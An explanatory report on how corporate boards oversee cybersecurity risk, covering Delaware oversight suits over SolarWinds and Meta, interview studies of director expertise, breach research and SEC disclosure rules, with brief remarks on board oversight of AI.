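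### SolarWinds: 26 months without a report

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. Its main product, Orion, needed access to those networks, which let Russian hackers enter customers' systems by corrupting Orion. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), which took its facts from the shareholders' complaint, the hackers infected the system used to build Orion as early as January 2019. They then hid malicious code in routine updates, which customers installed themselves. SolarWinds discovered the attack in December 2020 and estimated that it had affected up to 18,000 customers. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were among them. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

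Two warnings at SolarWinds went to executives and staff below the board, and nobody alleged that either reached a director. In April 2017 the company's cybersecurity strategist described security failures to technology and marketing executives. He resigned that year in an email to the chief marketing officer, complaining that the company had not made the changes he wanted. In November 2019 an outsider told the technology staff that one of the company's passwords was "solarwinds123". The password had been in use since at least 2017.

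SolarWinds listed its shares in October 2018. For the next 26 months, until the attack was discovered, the full board held no meeting or discussion on cybersecurity and received no committee report about it. The board had assigned the subject to two committees. In February 2019, executives briefed one of them, the nominating and governance committee. They stressed that the company's wide access to customers' systems made the risk serious, reported that it had used its incident-response procedure 94 times in 2018, and described it as only a "target of opportunity" so far. If the complaint's dates are right, hackers had already been inside the company's systems for about a month.

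Two months later the committee added cybersecurity to its charter. Its papers listed a possible follow-up discussion for January, apparently in 2020, but nobody scheduled it. The shareholders alleged that the audit committee never discussed cybersecurity. SolarWinds later produced minutes indicating that the audit committee had discussed it once, in April 2020.

Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock called the password "farcical" and the reporting system "subpar", but dismissed the suit. SolarWinds had two working committees responsible for the risk, and one had received a briefing, so the board had not utterly failed to set up a reporting system. Glasscock thought a prudent director would have worried about going 26 months without a report. But unless the directors knew that the committees were neglecting their job, failing to ask for one was carelessness, which the charter excused. He also allowed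 for the demands of becoming a listed company and then of the pandemic.

The shareholders' argument about red flags also failed. Glasscock treated the briefing as an example of oversight because it described a general threat and the company's response, and required no action from the board. The directors could not have ignored the password or the strategist's complaints in bad faith, since they had never heard of either. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

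SolarWinds had done slightly more on paper than Boeing had before the first crash, but what the full boards learned differed little. SolarWinds is also a clear example of filtered information, because employees and even an outsider knew of weaknesses that no director had heard about. The case that the directors underreacted, which is separate from whether they acted in bad faith, is stronger than at Marriott. The one committee that received a briefing learned that an attack on SolarWinds could spread to its customers. A second briefing would have taken an hour, though it might not have stopped a capable foreign intelligence operation.

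### Why poor security counted as business risk

The distinction between positive law and business risk was an obstacle for both suits. The plaintiffs tried to show that bad security was illegal, but each time the judge found that the rule was not binding or that the directors had not known of any violation. Marriott had to follow the card industry's standard because of its contracts with financial institutions, not because of legislation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that requires "reasonable" security, but the Marriott plaintiff did not show that the directors knew the company fell short of it. In the SolarWinds case, the Securities and Exchange Commission's guidance covered what companies disclose about cybersecurity, not how they secure their systems, and the New York Stock Exchange's guide was only advice.

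Marriott had broken a binding law, and Britain's data protection regulator fined it £18.4 million in 2020 under European privacy rules. Will gave the fine no weight because nothing suggested that the directors had knowingly permitted the violations. A plaintiff therefore has to prove both that the company broke the law and that its directors knew about the violation or deliberately neglected it.

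Judges have a practical reason for drawing the line here. A company can always spend more on security, and without a legal minimum, a court would have to decide how much was enough after a disaster, when hindsight bias is strongest. Will also stressed that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator", and Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board. The argument about outsiders seems weaker for SolarWinds, because its own updates carried the hackers into its customers' networks.

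Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, adds an argument about causation in *Directors' Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company's Cybersecurity* (2025). Shareholders must show that proper oversight would have prevented the company's loss. If the company was breaking the law, they only need to show that directors would have found out, because directors who discover lawbreaking have to stop it. But directors who discover a lawful but dangerous weakness may decide that fixing it isn't worth the money, so nobody can be sure that a better-informed board would have acted differently.

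Neither judge ruled out liability for business risk. Will wrote that corporate governance must evolve as the law and the risks do. Glasscock called cybersecurity mission-critical for online service providers and could imagine an extreme case in which directors would be liable, but he left the question open because the shareholders had not shown bad faith under any theory. Shareholders can lose even when a company has broken the law. *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk*, by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, lists three other suits that failed even though government investigations had found a history of violations. In some such cases the directors had not known of the violations, and in others they had taken steps to correct them.

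### Arlen's argument: a false promise can be the missing illegality

Arlen proposes that shareholders get around the obstacle by suing over the directors' failure to oversee what the company told its customers, rather than over the quality of its security. Weak security is usually lawful, but federal fraud statutes and the law that the FTC enforces prohibit materially misleading statements to customers about it. Other statutes prohibit false statements and false claims for payment made to the government.

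The argument works only for companies whose false security statements are themselves a mission-critical risk, which for Arlen means they could do lasting damage to revenue. This is most likely where a breach could seriously harm business or government customers, who may leave a supplier they no longer trust. The directors must also have knowingly neglected their duty to oversee the statements, and the statements must have caused the loss. Arlen thinks a board should meet that duty by making one of its committees responsible for the accuracy of the company's security claims and requiring managers to report any gap between those claims and the actual systems.

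SolarWinds seems to fit well. From late 2017 the company published a security statement on its website and sent it to customers. In it, the company claimed to follow a well-known federal cybersecurity framework, develop its software securely and use good password practices. Internally, though, it gave itself the lowest score, zero, on 25 of the framework's controls in 2018 and a score of one on 50 more. A 2019 internal assessment against the government's requirements for suppliers found that it could show compliance with only 6% of 325 controls. An executive who helped to write the security statement had privately described the company's critical assets as "very vulnerable".

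Arlen concludes that the shareholders would probably have won on this theory. Either the board did not require managers to report such gaps, or it knew about them and let the false statements stand. Either would breach its duty. She concedes that the record does not show which happened, or whether managers deceived the directors. Her facts also come largely from allegations, many of them in a case the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped in November 2025 before trial.

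Arlen's argument is weakest on the first of her two possibilities. A board that never asked managers to compare the website with the audits may not have thought of it, and Glasscock had already excused directors who went 26 months without asking about security at all. Arlen answers that courts impose more specific duties for mission-critical legal risks, which makes it harder for directors to plead good faith. That is a fair reading of the Blue Bell and first Boeing rulings, but those boards had no committee responsible for the danger. SolarWinds had two, and a judge could easily decide that their general responsibility for cybersecurity covered statements about it. The illegality Arlen identifies is plausible and would probably have made the case closer, but it isn't evidence of what the directors knew.

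Causation would also be difficult to prove. Arlen notes that SolarWinds's licence revenue fell by more than a quarter after the attack, while Marriott's share price recovered quickly. She takes this as a sign that the lies drove customers away. But the SolarWinds attack let foreign spies into customers' own networks, which would have frightened them even if the company had been candid. Comparing two companies that differ in so many ways cannot separate the effect of the breach from that of the false statements.

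Arlen's theory would not have helped Marriott's shareholders. State attorneys general accused the company of misrepresentation as well as poor security, and the Arkansas Attorney General's *State of Arkansas v. Marriott International, Inc* (2024) resolved both allegations. But Arlen thinks false statements about ordinary personal data seldom threaten a company's future, because people assume criminals already have their details. A federal court had also found that the statements Marriott's investors challenged, including some about protecting customer data, were not materially misleading.

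If courts adopted the theory, boards could comply by improving security or by promising less. Arlen expects competition to push them towards better security, since business customers demand assurances before they buy. That is plausible for network software, where large customers can insist on an audit. But where customers cannot judge the danger or switch to another supplier, a company could remove the promise without fixing the weakness.

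### Meta: a legal duty with the company's name on it

Facebook knew from its own dealings with the FTC that its privacy practices carried legal risk. In 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and the FTC made the resulting order final in 2012. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years for twenty years.

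In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' data without their permission. A researcher had collected the data through a personality quiz. A few hundred thousand people installed it, but Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect data about their users' friends too, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook had known about the transfer since a newspaper report in December 2015. It asked the firm to delete the data and did not tell the users.

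The FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Shareholders had already begun to sue. They wanted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, and other current and former directors and officers to reimburse the company for more than $8 billion in penalties and legal costs, including the FTC penalty. They alleged that the defendants had knowingly let Facebook violate the order, that the board had agreed to an inflated penalty to keep the FTC from pursuing Zuckerberg personally, and that Zuckerberg had sold shares while he knew about the undisclosed problem.

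The order was positive law, so the defendants could not describe compliance with it as a business risk to weigh against profit. It also named the company and prescribed regular assessments, which made it much harder for directors to say they had not known what the law required. Will had cited an earlier ruling in the Facebook dispute to support the point that courts are more likely to find directors liable when a board fails to monitor the company's compliance with positive law. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster allowed the Meta suit to proceed in 2023.

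In their defence, the directors maintained that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook and that the company had worked to comply with the order. PwC, Facebook's outside assessor, had found the company's privacy controls effective over the two years to February 2017, a period that included Facebook's discovery of the data transfer. A director who relied on that report might have been wrong without acting in bad faith. The FTC later found the same privacy programme badly deficient, which shows how little assurance a required assessment can offer.

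The trial, which could have tested how much each director knew, opened on 16 July 2025 before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, without a jury. Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified on the first day and defended the FTC settlement. The next day, before Zuckerberg or the other prominent defendants testified, the two sides announced that they had settled. The amount, which they did not disclose at the time, was $190 million, payable to Meta. The court approved the deal in 2026.

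The payment is less than Boeing's $237.5 million and about 2.4% of the $8 billion the shareholders had sought. The discount could mean that the claim was weak, or that both sides wanted to avoid the risk of a judgment and the defendants wanted to avoid testifying. We can infer little from it about whether the board underreacted. The best evidence would have been the directors' testimony about what they asked between December 2015 and March 2018, but the settlement ended the trial before most of them could testify.

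### A founder with most of the votes

Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta, and holds a special class of shares with ten votes each. These give him about 60% of the votes, although he owns only about an eighth of the company. He can therefore elect or remove any director. In 2019 most of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported a proposal for an independent chair, but his votes defeated it.

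This control matters in derivative suits as well as in the boardroom. When a shareholder sues without first asking the board to do so, a judge considers each director separately. Under the test that Delaware now uses, as Vice Chancellor Will set it out, the judge asks whether the director gained personally from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who did or does. The suit can proceed only if at least one of these is true of at least half the board. At Marriott, the fund challenged the independence of only four of the fourteen directors who would have considered a demand to sue. Where one defendant can remove any director, a shareholder can question the independence of many more, though a founder's voting power alone does not prove that a director is beholden.

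Zuckerberg's control of Meta matters even more when a warning reaches the board. Boeing's directors were slow to challenge Dennis Muilenburg, but they eventually removed him. Meta's board could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his shares to replace the board. A director who objects to his decision on a risk can try to persuade him, resign or speak publicly, but cannot expect to outvote him for long. Deferring to him is therefore rational, and Morck's remedies of an independent chair and private meetings would do less to reduce that deference.

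A founder's control has advantages too. Zuckerberg can order an expensive repair without fearing that impatient investors will remove him. He also owned about an eighth of the shares, so he indirectly bore roughly $600 million of the FTC's penalty, far more than an ordinary director would lose. But this gives him a financial reason to prevent only harm that costs the company money. It did not lead Facebook to tell users about the data transfer in 2015, when saying nothing must have seemed likely to cost the company less.

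The FTC tried to reduce this dependence in its 2019 settlement. The settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove alone, and made him personally certify the company's compliance. A false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties. These terms changed who would hear about privacy and what Zuckerberg had to lose, and the shareholders' suit could not easily have changed either.

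### Have oversight claims grown too large?

Some judges worry that suits like these have become too common. Glasscock complained that oversight claims had "bloomed like dandelions" since the Blue Bell decision, because a plaintiff needs only a corporate disaster that the directors obviously did not prevent. Zurn showed a similar concern in August 2026, when she declined to hold Boeing's thorough reporting against its directors.

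The size of the claims strengthens this argument. An $8 billion demand far exceeds what most directors earn or could pay, so even a small chance of losing may push them to settle a weak case. Insurers pass the cost of settling on to companies in general. Allen's worry that qualified people would refuse to serve applies most to companies with dangerous technology, whose boards most need such people.

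The record of these suits is somewhat reassuring. Filings have grown much more than liability. Weinstein and colleagues count several early victories for shareholders after Blue Bell, followed by a run of dismissals that included Marriott and SolarWinds. The large figure at Meta came mainly from a penalty the company had already paid for breaking an order it had accepted, and at least one defendant, Zuckerberg, was rich enough to pay all of it. The stronger objection to the system is that these suits reach the wrong cases. They can threaten a board over the violation of a known order, even if it monitored compliance well in other respects, while sparing a board that went 26 months without discussing its most serious technical risk.

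### When the threat is newer than the law

These rulings give directors a strong reason to set up a reporting system for dangers the law does not yet address, but only a weak reason to act on what it shows. In *The Board of Directors' Duty of Oversight and Cybersecurity*, Eduardo Gallardo, a partner at one of the law firms that defended Marriott's directors, advised boards to hold regular, well-documented discussions. Other law firms gave similar advice after the Boeing rulings. Following it would have led to more discussion at SolarWinds. But a board can follow this advice and still accept a slow repair every time, as Marriott's did, without risking liability.

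The rule that directors are liable for violations they knew about also gives them a reason not to ask whether the company's security is lawful, because the answer may create a duty to act. Courts limit this temptation by punishing boards that set up no oversight system at all, but at SolarWinds a single briefing to a committee was enough to meet that requirement.

Judges have good reasons not to invent technical standards after a disaster, and legislators and regulators are better placed to write them, but they can act too late. The FTC imposed its order on Facebook only after finding earlier deception, and the penalty came years after the data had left the company. Until there is a binding rule for a new technology, including AI, courts will mostly let directors decide how much danger to accept, and their shareholders may bear only part of the harm.

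## Interviews with directors about cybersecurity

After the Boeing and Marriott rulings, law firms advised boards to discuss their main risks regularly and document the discussions well. Minutes can prove that a discussion took place, but they seldom show whether the directors understood what they heard. Two groups of researchers have tried to find out by interviewing directors and the people who brief them about cybersecurity.

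For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, 11 security executives and 7 consultants who advise boards. They conclude that directors without expertise often provide symbolic oversight, which follows accepted procedures but does not test what management says. The directors sincerely believed that this oversight worked, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a deliberate show for outsiders.

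### Two ways of hearing a briefing

The researchers classed directors as experts based on the directors' own assessments and on whether they had ever been directly responsible for managing cybersecurity. Five of the 20 qualified, and each had spent between 5 and 18 years in senior technical jobs. Most of the non-experts also had oversight duties, since 17 of the 20 directors served on a committee that oversaw cybersecurity at one or more of their companies.

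The contrast between expert and non-expert directors comes from interviewees' accounts of ordinary board meetings, not from a comparison of their reactions to the same briefing. In those accounts, both groups received the security chief's reports and asked questions, but non-experts tended to ask how the company was doing or whether a breach in the news could happen to them too. One expert director said that some relied on lists of questions from professional bodies without fully understanding them. Many of the other questions were requests for basic explanations, which taught the directors something but did not test the company's defences.

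Expert directors differed from other directors more in their follow-up questions than in their first ones. A consultant said that anyone could find a first question in a beginner's guide, but that the second through fifth mattered more because they depended on the answers. One expert director described briefings at which board members nodded and thanked the security chief without having understood, and called this a "dialogue of the deaf". Another expert learned by questioning a security chief that the chief was concentrating on keeping intruders out and not assuming that some would get in. The company replaced that person. Similar questions would have been useful at Marriott in February 2017, when hackers had been inside Starwood's network for over two years.

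Two directors at different companies volunteered for extra work. One, an expert who was also a serving chief information officer, proposed an independent review of the company's security. When colleagues asked why, the director answered, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The company's security chief told the researchers that the review would not have happened without the director and that it forced the team to measure how good its defences were. The other director, a non-expert, met the security executives every two months to go through their work in detail. That company's chief information officer described the meetings as three to four hours of training for the director. The training may help the company later, but in the meantime it took up the executives' time without improving security.

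Interviewees' opinions about the value of expertise depended heavily on whether they had it. These are the shares of each group that answered yes to three questions:

| Question | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions? | 23% | 100% | 92% |
| Is it a concern that security chiefs filter their reports? | 38% | 80% | 75% |
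| Does effective oversight require expertise on the board? | 33% | 80% | 75% |

The percentages for expert directors rest on five people, and none of the others rests on more than 16.

### Security chiefs who teach their supervisors

Boards that could not judge security often learned about it from the company's own security chief. Nearly all the security chiefs described training directors, either at board meetings or informally. Some also told the board what a good security programme looked like, how mature the company's own programme should become and which kind of audit to order. They helped decide what they would report to the board because, as one put it, boards "really don't know what they want to know".

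In an online appendix, Lowry and colleagues quote a security chief who took a published list of ten questions that boards should ask, filled in the answers and gave them to the directors in advance. The researchers call such an arrangement circular governance, because executives set the terms on which the board supervises them. Much of what executives teach directors is probably honest, and a board that refused the teaching would know even less. But a security chief who has overlooked a danger will also leave it out of the lesson, and the directors will have no separate standard to reveal the omission.

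Some security chiefs also leave things out on purpose. One recalled working under a chief information officer who wanted every presentation to show performance in the best possible light, so the board heard that work was on track when it was not going so smoothly. The researchers asked 33 more security chiefs what share of their peers filtered reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40%, and only one person answered zero. The survey is decent evidence that filtering is familiar in the profession, but the 40% figure is unreliable because only 2% of those invited took part and they were guessing about other people.

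Most non-expert directors doubted that security chiefs would or could hide much. One argued that a security chief had every reason to disclose a bad audit, because doing so would help win a larger budget. That incentive is weaker where the security chief's boss controls the presentation and would look bad if the audit were disclosed.

Directors relied on the security chief because they could not judge cybersecurity themselves. They were not deferring to a powerful figure, as Boeing's directors may have done with Dennis Muilenburg, since security chiefs typically rank at least two levels below the chief executive. Scarce expertise and filtered information, two of the candidate causes of underreaction, reinforce each other, because an executive can leave more out of a report when directors will not notice.

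### How many boards have an expert

The share of boards with a cybersecurity expert depends largely on who counts as an expert. In 2020, Lowry and colleagues read the annual-meeting statements to shareholders of 1,000 companies drawn at random from the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market by value. Of these companies, 14.7% disclosed at least one director with cybersecurity or related skills, and 13.2% mentioned experience in cybersecurity or privacy in a director's biography. Every company disclosed a financial expert. A 2023 analysis of the larger companies in the S&P 500 found cybersecurity experts on 12% of boards.

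The National Association of Corporate Directors' *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) cites a count by the accounting firm EY in which 86% of the hundred largest American companies either said they sought cybersecurity expertise on their boards or mentioned it in at least one director's biography. These companies are much larger than those behind the earlier figure, and EY's count is five years more recent. Still, a gap this wide probably reflects EY's looser definition more than any sharp increase in recruiting.

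Few directors have expertise in cybersecurity, even on the committees that handle it. *Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (Proudfoot and Madnick, 2026) cites a study of 239 directors who served on cybersecurity committees at 62 companies. One had formal education in the subject, five had training or certificates and 16 had relevant practical experience. Even if these groups did not overlap, they made up only 9% of the directors studied.

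### Why non-experts did not recruit experts

All the directors whom Lowry and colleagues interviewed regarded cybersecurity as one of the most critical risks to their companies. Most non-experts admitted that boards knew less about it than about other subjects. In an earlier survey of 577 American directors, cybersecurity ranked last of 19 areas for how effective directors thought their boards were. Still, the non-experts in the interviews mostly missed how far this lack of knowledge weakened their own oversight.

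The directors gave practical reasons for not recruiting specialists. They said that few security experts have the broad business experience boards want, that a seat for one leaves less room for other skills, and that other directors might rely on the expert too much. Lowry and colleagues doubt that these reasons are enough, because large companies could attract such people if they tried and boards can add seats. One company in the study was among the hundred largest in America and especially exposed to attacks. It had recently appointed new directors, but none was a cybersecurity expert.

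The researchers give more weight to another explanation, that non-experts thought they were already doing the job well. They received the reports, asked the recommended questions and could hire consultants, and they relied on their general experience for the rest. "We're in the judgment business, we're not in the expertise business," one said. Another non-expert invited the company's security chief to join the interview. When the researchers asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight, the director replied, "I don't see how it would." The security chief disagreed, predicting that oversight would be deeper and more structured.

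If this explanation is right, the threat of a lawsuit will do little to improve oversight of this kind. Directors who believe they are doing their duty see no reason to change, and their sincerity also protects them in court, because Delaware's test requires bad faith. A suit could still push a board like SolarWinds's to put security on the agenda, but it would be much less likely to improve the questions directors ask about it.

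### Budgets and embarrassment in Britain

In *Where Are We On Cyber?* (2025), Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse report similar problems at large British companies. They interviewed six executives, four outside directors, five security chiefs and three consultants. Nine of the 18 sat on boards, which in Britain usually include several executives. The median company had 94,000 employees.

Most of these interviewees said that boards helped decide only one thing about cybersecurity, the size of the budget. One security chief said the board always asked, "Are we giving you enough money?" Another had to explain to the board that the company needed less money for security and more challenge from its directors. Knowing the budget does not tell a board how much danger remains. Boards decide directly on other risks, such as whether to enter a new market. The researchers suggest that boards make similar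 choices about security, such as which countries the company may store data in and how long an outage it will tolerate.

The researchers also argue that directors avoid technical questions because they fear exposing their ignorance. One outside director said that words such as "firewall" gave board members a "confidence issue", and another thought an executive could "probably get away with an awful lot". Only four of the 18 interviewees made this point, and they were mostly describing other people. But a consultant in the American study also said that boards did not want to be embarrassed by asking what an acronym meant.

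The same director could easily have both this fear and the confidence of the American non-experts, though the two seem to conflict. A director may be sure that the board as a whole is doing its job and still not ask about an unfamiliar term. Both attitudes lead to fewer follow-up questions, but they call for different responses. A private session with an adviser may help an embarrassed director, but a confident one sees no need for it.

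Because directors did not press them, security chiefs and their superiors largely decided what the board would hear. Opdenbusch and colleagues describe this as a power imbalance in favour of security chiefs, though some of them had little other power. One interviewee had met chief executives who would not let their security chiefs "within a hundred miles of the board". At one company, the finance chief presented the security chief's material and carried the board's questions back. Another interviewee, who chaired several boards, wanted to hear about cybersecurity only from the chief executive. Intermediaries like these can put technical language into terms a board understands, but each also has a chance to soften the message.

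### Interviewees with a stake in the answer

Both groups of researchers relied on introductions to find interviewees, rather than choosing them at random. The British researchers found their first contacts through advisers to a programme that the government's cybersecurity agency helped to fund. Those contacts probably cared more about security than most executives, so the typical board may handle it worse than the boards they described. The British interviews also date from the first half of 2021, and boards have spent far more time on cybersecurity since.

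A more serious problem is that nearly everyone interviewed had an interest in the answer. Expert directors benefit if boards value expertise, consultants sell it, and security chiefs may hope for an ally on the board. Non-experts who called expertise essential would be arguing for their own replacement. The opinions in the table above roughly match these interests, and Lowry and colleagues concede that self-serving bias is likely.

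The most credible statements went against the speaker's interest. A security chief admitted that an expert director had to push the team to improve. Another security chief asked for less money and more challenge, and one-third of the non-experts agreed that effective oversight required expertise. These statements make it likely that expertise changes what happens in the boardroom. Neither study measured breaches, so the statements cannot show that expertise makes companies safer.

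### Do expert boards have fewer breaches?

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* tests the link between directors' expertise and breaches at 3,811 listed American companies between 2010 and 2021. It counts directors as experts if they have a degree related to information technology. Companies with a larger share of such directors did not have significantly fewer total breaches or malware attacks, but they had fewer breaches of three kinds that often exploit human error. For each increase of one standard deviation in the share, companies had 6% fewer phishing breaches than average, 5.5% fewer breaches through misconfigured systems and 7.5% fewer through unauthorized access. Companies with more such directors also lost fewer records to attackers.

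A standard deviation here was only one percentage point, so these effects are larger than they sound. On a board of ten, adding one such director raises the share by ten points, which by the same arithmetic would mean 60% fewer phishing breaches. That figure is implausibly large, probably because the estimate rests on very few cases. Directors with these degrees made up about 0.1% of the average board, which implies that they appeared in at most a few hundred of the 22,106 yearly company records. Phishing breaches occurred in 0.3% of all records, so at the ordinary rate those few hundred would have contained about one, and finding none would be only weak evidence of an effect.

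A degree is also a poor measure of the expertise that interviewees had in mind. A director who studied computing decades ago would count as an expert, while a former security chief with a history degree would not. The paper's other main finding is that companies added directors with these degrees after breaches and then had fewer breaches in total. But a company would probably have had fewer breaches after an unusually bad year anyway.

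In her doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Frank examined 1,080 breaches between 2004 and 2021 and found that companies with technology committees or expert directors mostly had more breaches. She attributes this to companies often making these appointments in response to an attack. After adjusting for lasting differences between companies, she found fewer breaches where boards had a dedicated cybersecurity committee. This is the most encouraging result for committees, although companies that set one up may well improve their security in other ways at the same time.

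Company size may matter too. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* covers Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Directors' ties to technology companies and chief executives' experience in information technology each reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies compared with smaller ones. Large companies may have more resources to act on good advice.

There is less evidence about how well companies handle breaches. A 2016 study by Julia Higgs and colleagues found that share prices fell less after a breach at companies with technology committees, but that may only show that investors expected these companies to cope better. Researchers have examined 208 sessions of a tabletop game about security decisions, 44 of which included board members, and found that players' backgrounds made no significant difference to their performance. The game may be too simple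 to reward expertise, but the result is some reason to doubt that experts will make better decisions.

None of these studies observed what directors asked in meetings. If the benefit of expertise comes from follow-up questions, counting degrees and committees will measure it only roughly.

### Is a specialist director the right remedy?

Proudfoot and Madnick agree that boards know too little about cybersecurity but think recruiting specialists is the wrong response. They draw on interviews with more than 75 directors and executives to argue that technical knowledge goes out of date too quickly. They quote a director who serves as the technology specialist on several boards, lives in Silicon Valley and still has "a hard time keeping up". They would rather boards focus on choosing good security executives, watching how those executives perform in real and simulated incidents, and hiring consultants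 where necessary. Most directors have spent their careers judging executives, so this plan relies on a skill they already have.

Another objection is that having one expert encourages the other directors to stop thinking about the subject. NACD warns boards against handing one person a responsibility that all directors share. One of the British outside directors agreed, even though their own informed questions had led the company to send more technical people to board meetings. In the American interviews, a security chief praised this reliance on one expert, saying that after a presentation, board members could look to their expert colleague and say, "thumbs up?" If the expert's knowledge is out of date, nobody else in the room is likely to notice.

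Companies raised similar objections when the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring them to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise, a requirement it later dropped. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange doubted that enough people had both this expertise and the other experience a director needs, and expected smaller companies to lose the competition for them.

Proudfoot and Madnick suggest that boards assess how clear and relevant a security chief's briefings are, but this may lead directors to judge the chief by the wrong qualities. A consultant told Lowry and colleagues about security chiefs who used their likability to reassure boards "when things weren't going well", and such people would do well on that test. They would find it harder to talk their way through a simulated attack, provided that someone else designs it. Expert directors also warned that non-experts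 may not know which review to order from a consultant or whether the consultant did it properly. A board therefore needs specialist knowledge, which should come from someone who answers to the board and not to management.

Knowledge of particular attacks and tools does go out of date, but the habit of asking for evidence does so less quickly. The expert director who proposed an independent review did not need the latest technical knowledge to do so. A board could make such reviews routine without recruiting anyone, and for many companies that would probably be enough. The case for a specialist director is much stronger at a company like SolarWinds, whose product gave attackers a way into its customers' networks. Other directors there might defer to the specialist, but that danger seems manageable if they keep asking questions, as directors did at one company in the American study that already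 had an expert.

In *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lowry and colleagues name AI as another field where directors increasingly need technical knowledge. Knowledge of AI goes out of date at least as fast as knowledge of network security, so an expert director would have to work hard to stay current. Frontier AI developers should find expert directors more easily than a retailer would, and OpenAI already has some on its board. But a director may understand a danger and still accept it, as the record of banks with more financial experts on their boards before the 2007–2008 crisis suggests.

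## Disclosure rules: what companies say about board oversight of cyber risk and AI

A shareholder who wants to know how a board handles a technical danger depends mainly on what the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to describe each year how their boards oversee cybersecurity. It has no such requirement for AI. More than four in five companies in the S&P 500 now warn investors about risks from AI, but fewer than a quarter describe how their boards oversee AI.

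### What the 2023 rule requires

Before 2023, companies decided for themselves how the general disclosure rules applied to cyberattacks, using guidance that the SEC's staff issued in 2011 and the Commission expanded in 2018. They reported only 43% of 2021 breaches in SEC filings and took 79 days on average to report them, according to SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*. In July 2023, the SEC voted three to two to adopt a specific rule on cybersecurity disclosure, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023).

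The SEC (2023) requires a company to describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages material risks from cyberattacks, what its managers do about them and how its board oversees them. If a board committee oversees these risks, the company must name it and explain how its members learn about them.

The other duty is to report individual attacks that are material, meaning they would be likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder. Once a company finds an incident material, it has four business days to report it on Form 8-K, which companies use for news they must disclose before their next regular report. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely effect on the company. The attorney general can allow a delay if immediate disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

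The four business days run from when a company determines that an attack is material, not from when it discovers the attack, though it may not unreasonably delay that determination. Marriott announced its breach on 30 November 2018, twelve weeks after the first alert but only eleven days after learning that the intruders had guests' personal information. If the rule had applied and Marriott had found the breach material on the day it learned this, it would have had to disclose the breach by 26 November, only four days earlier than it did.

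Materiality also depends on how harm affects shareholders. The SEC told companies to consider their reputation and customer relationships as well as immediate costs, which accounts for some of the harm to other people. But if an attack hurts customers badly and costs shareholders little, the company may not have to report it.

### Questions the SEC left out

The SEC's March 2022 proposal would have required companies to disclose how often their directors discussed cybersecurity, and whether and how the directors considered it as part of business strategy. The final rule dropped both requirements. SolarWinds' full board went 26 months without discussing cybersecurity, but under the final rule the company could have truthfully reported that a committee was responsible for it and that executives had briefed that committee. Having to disclose how often directors discussed cybersecurity would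 have made the gap much harder to hide.

The SEC also dropped a proposed requirement to disclose any cybersecurity expertise on the board. The proposal did not define expertise but listed possible evidence of it, such as earlier jobs and certificates. It also included a safe harbour so that directors identified as experts would face no extra liability. Supporters said that investors needed the information to vote on directors. Opponents expected the requirement to make companies compete for scarce specialists. Some also feared that boards would become less diverse, that companies would pay for the specialists out of their security budgets, or that hackers and foreign states would target the experts. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported the other disclosures about boards but asked the SEC to reconsider this one.

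After objections, the SEC dropped its proposal that companies disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise, for two reasons. It argued that managers design and run most security processes, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy often oversee that work effectively without specialist knowledge, as they do with other technical subjects. It also doubted that the information was material for every company, and thought a company that considered an expert necessary would probably mention having one.

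The first reason is a claim about how boards behave, and later interviews by Lowry and colleagues give good grounds to doubt it. In those interviews, security chiefs described training the directors who were meant to supervise them. The second reason is more persuasive as a matter of securities law, but the companies that most need an expert may be those whose directors see no need for one, and they will leave the subject out of their disclosures.

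### Counting the incident reports

Between December 2023 and early 2025, 54 companies filed 80 reports of cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, according to Compliance Hub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. That is a small number for a market with several thousand listed companies. Only 26 of the reports used the item that the SEC rule created for material incidents. Companies filed the rest, about two-thirds, voluntarily under more general items, without declaring the incident material. Some of these companies had not yet decided whether it was material, and some companies filed more than once, so the share of incidents that companies judged immaterial is uncertain.

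The item a company files under is also a poor guide to how serious it thought an attack was. In January 2024 Microsoft reported, under the item for material incidents, that hackers linked to a foreign state had taken information from the email accounts of some of its senior leaders. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it did not yet know whether its finances would suffer. In May 2024 the head of the SEC division that reviews filings asked companies to use that item only for incidents they had found to be material, so a later fall in such reports need not mean that attacks had become less harmful.

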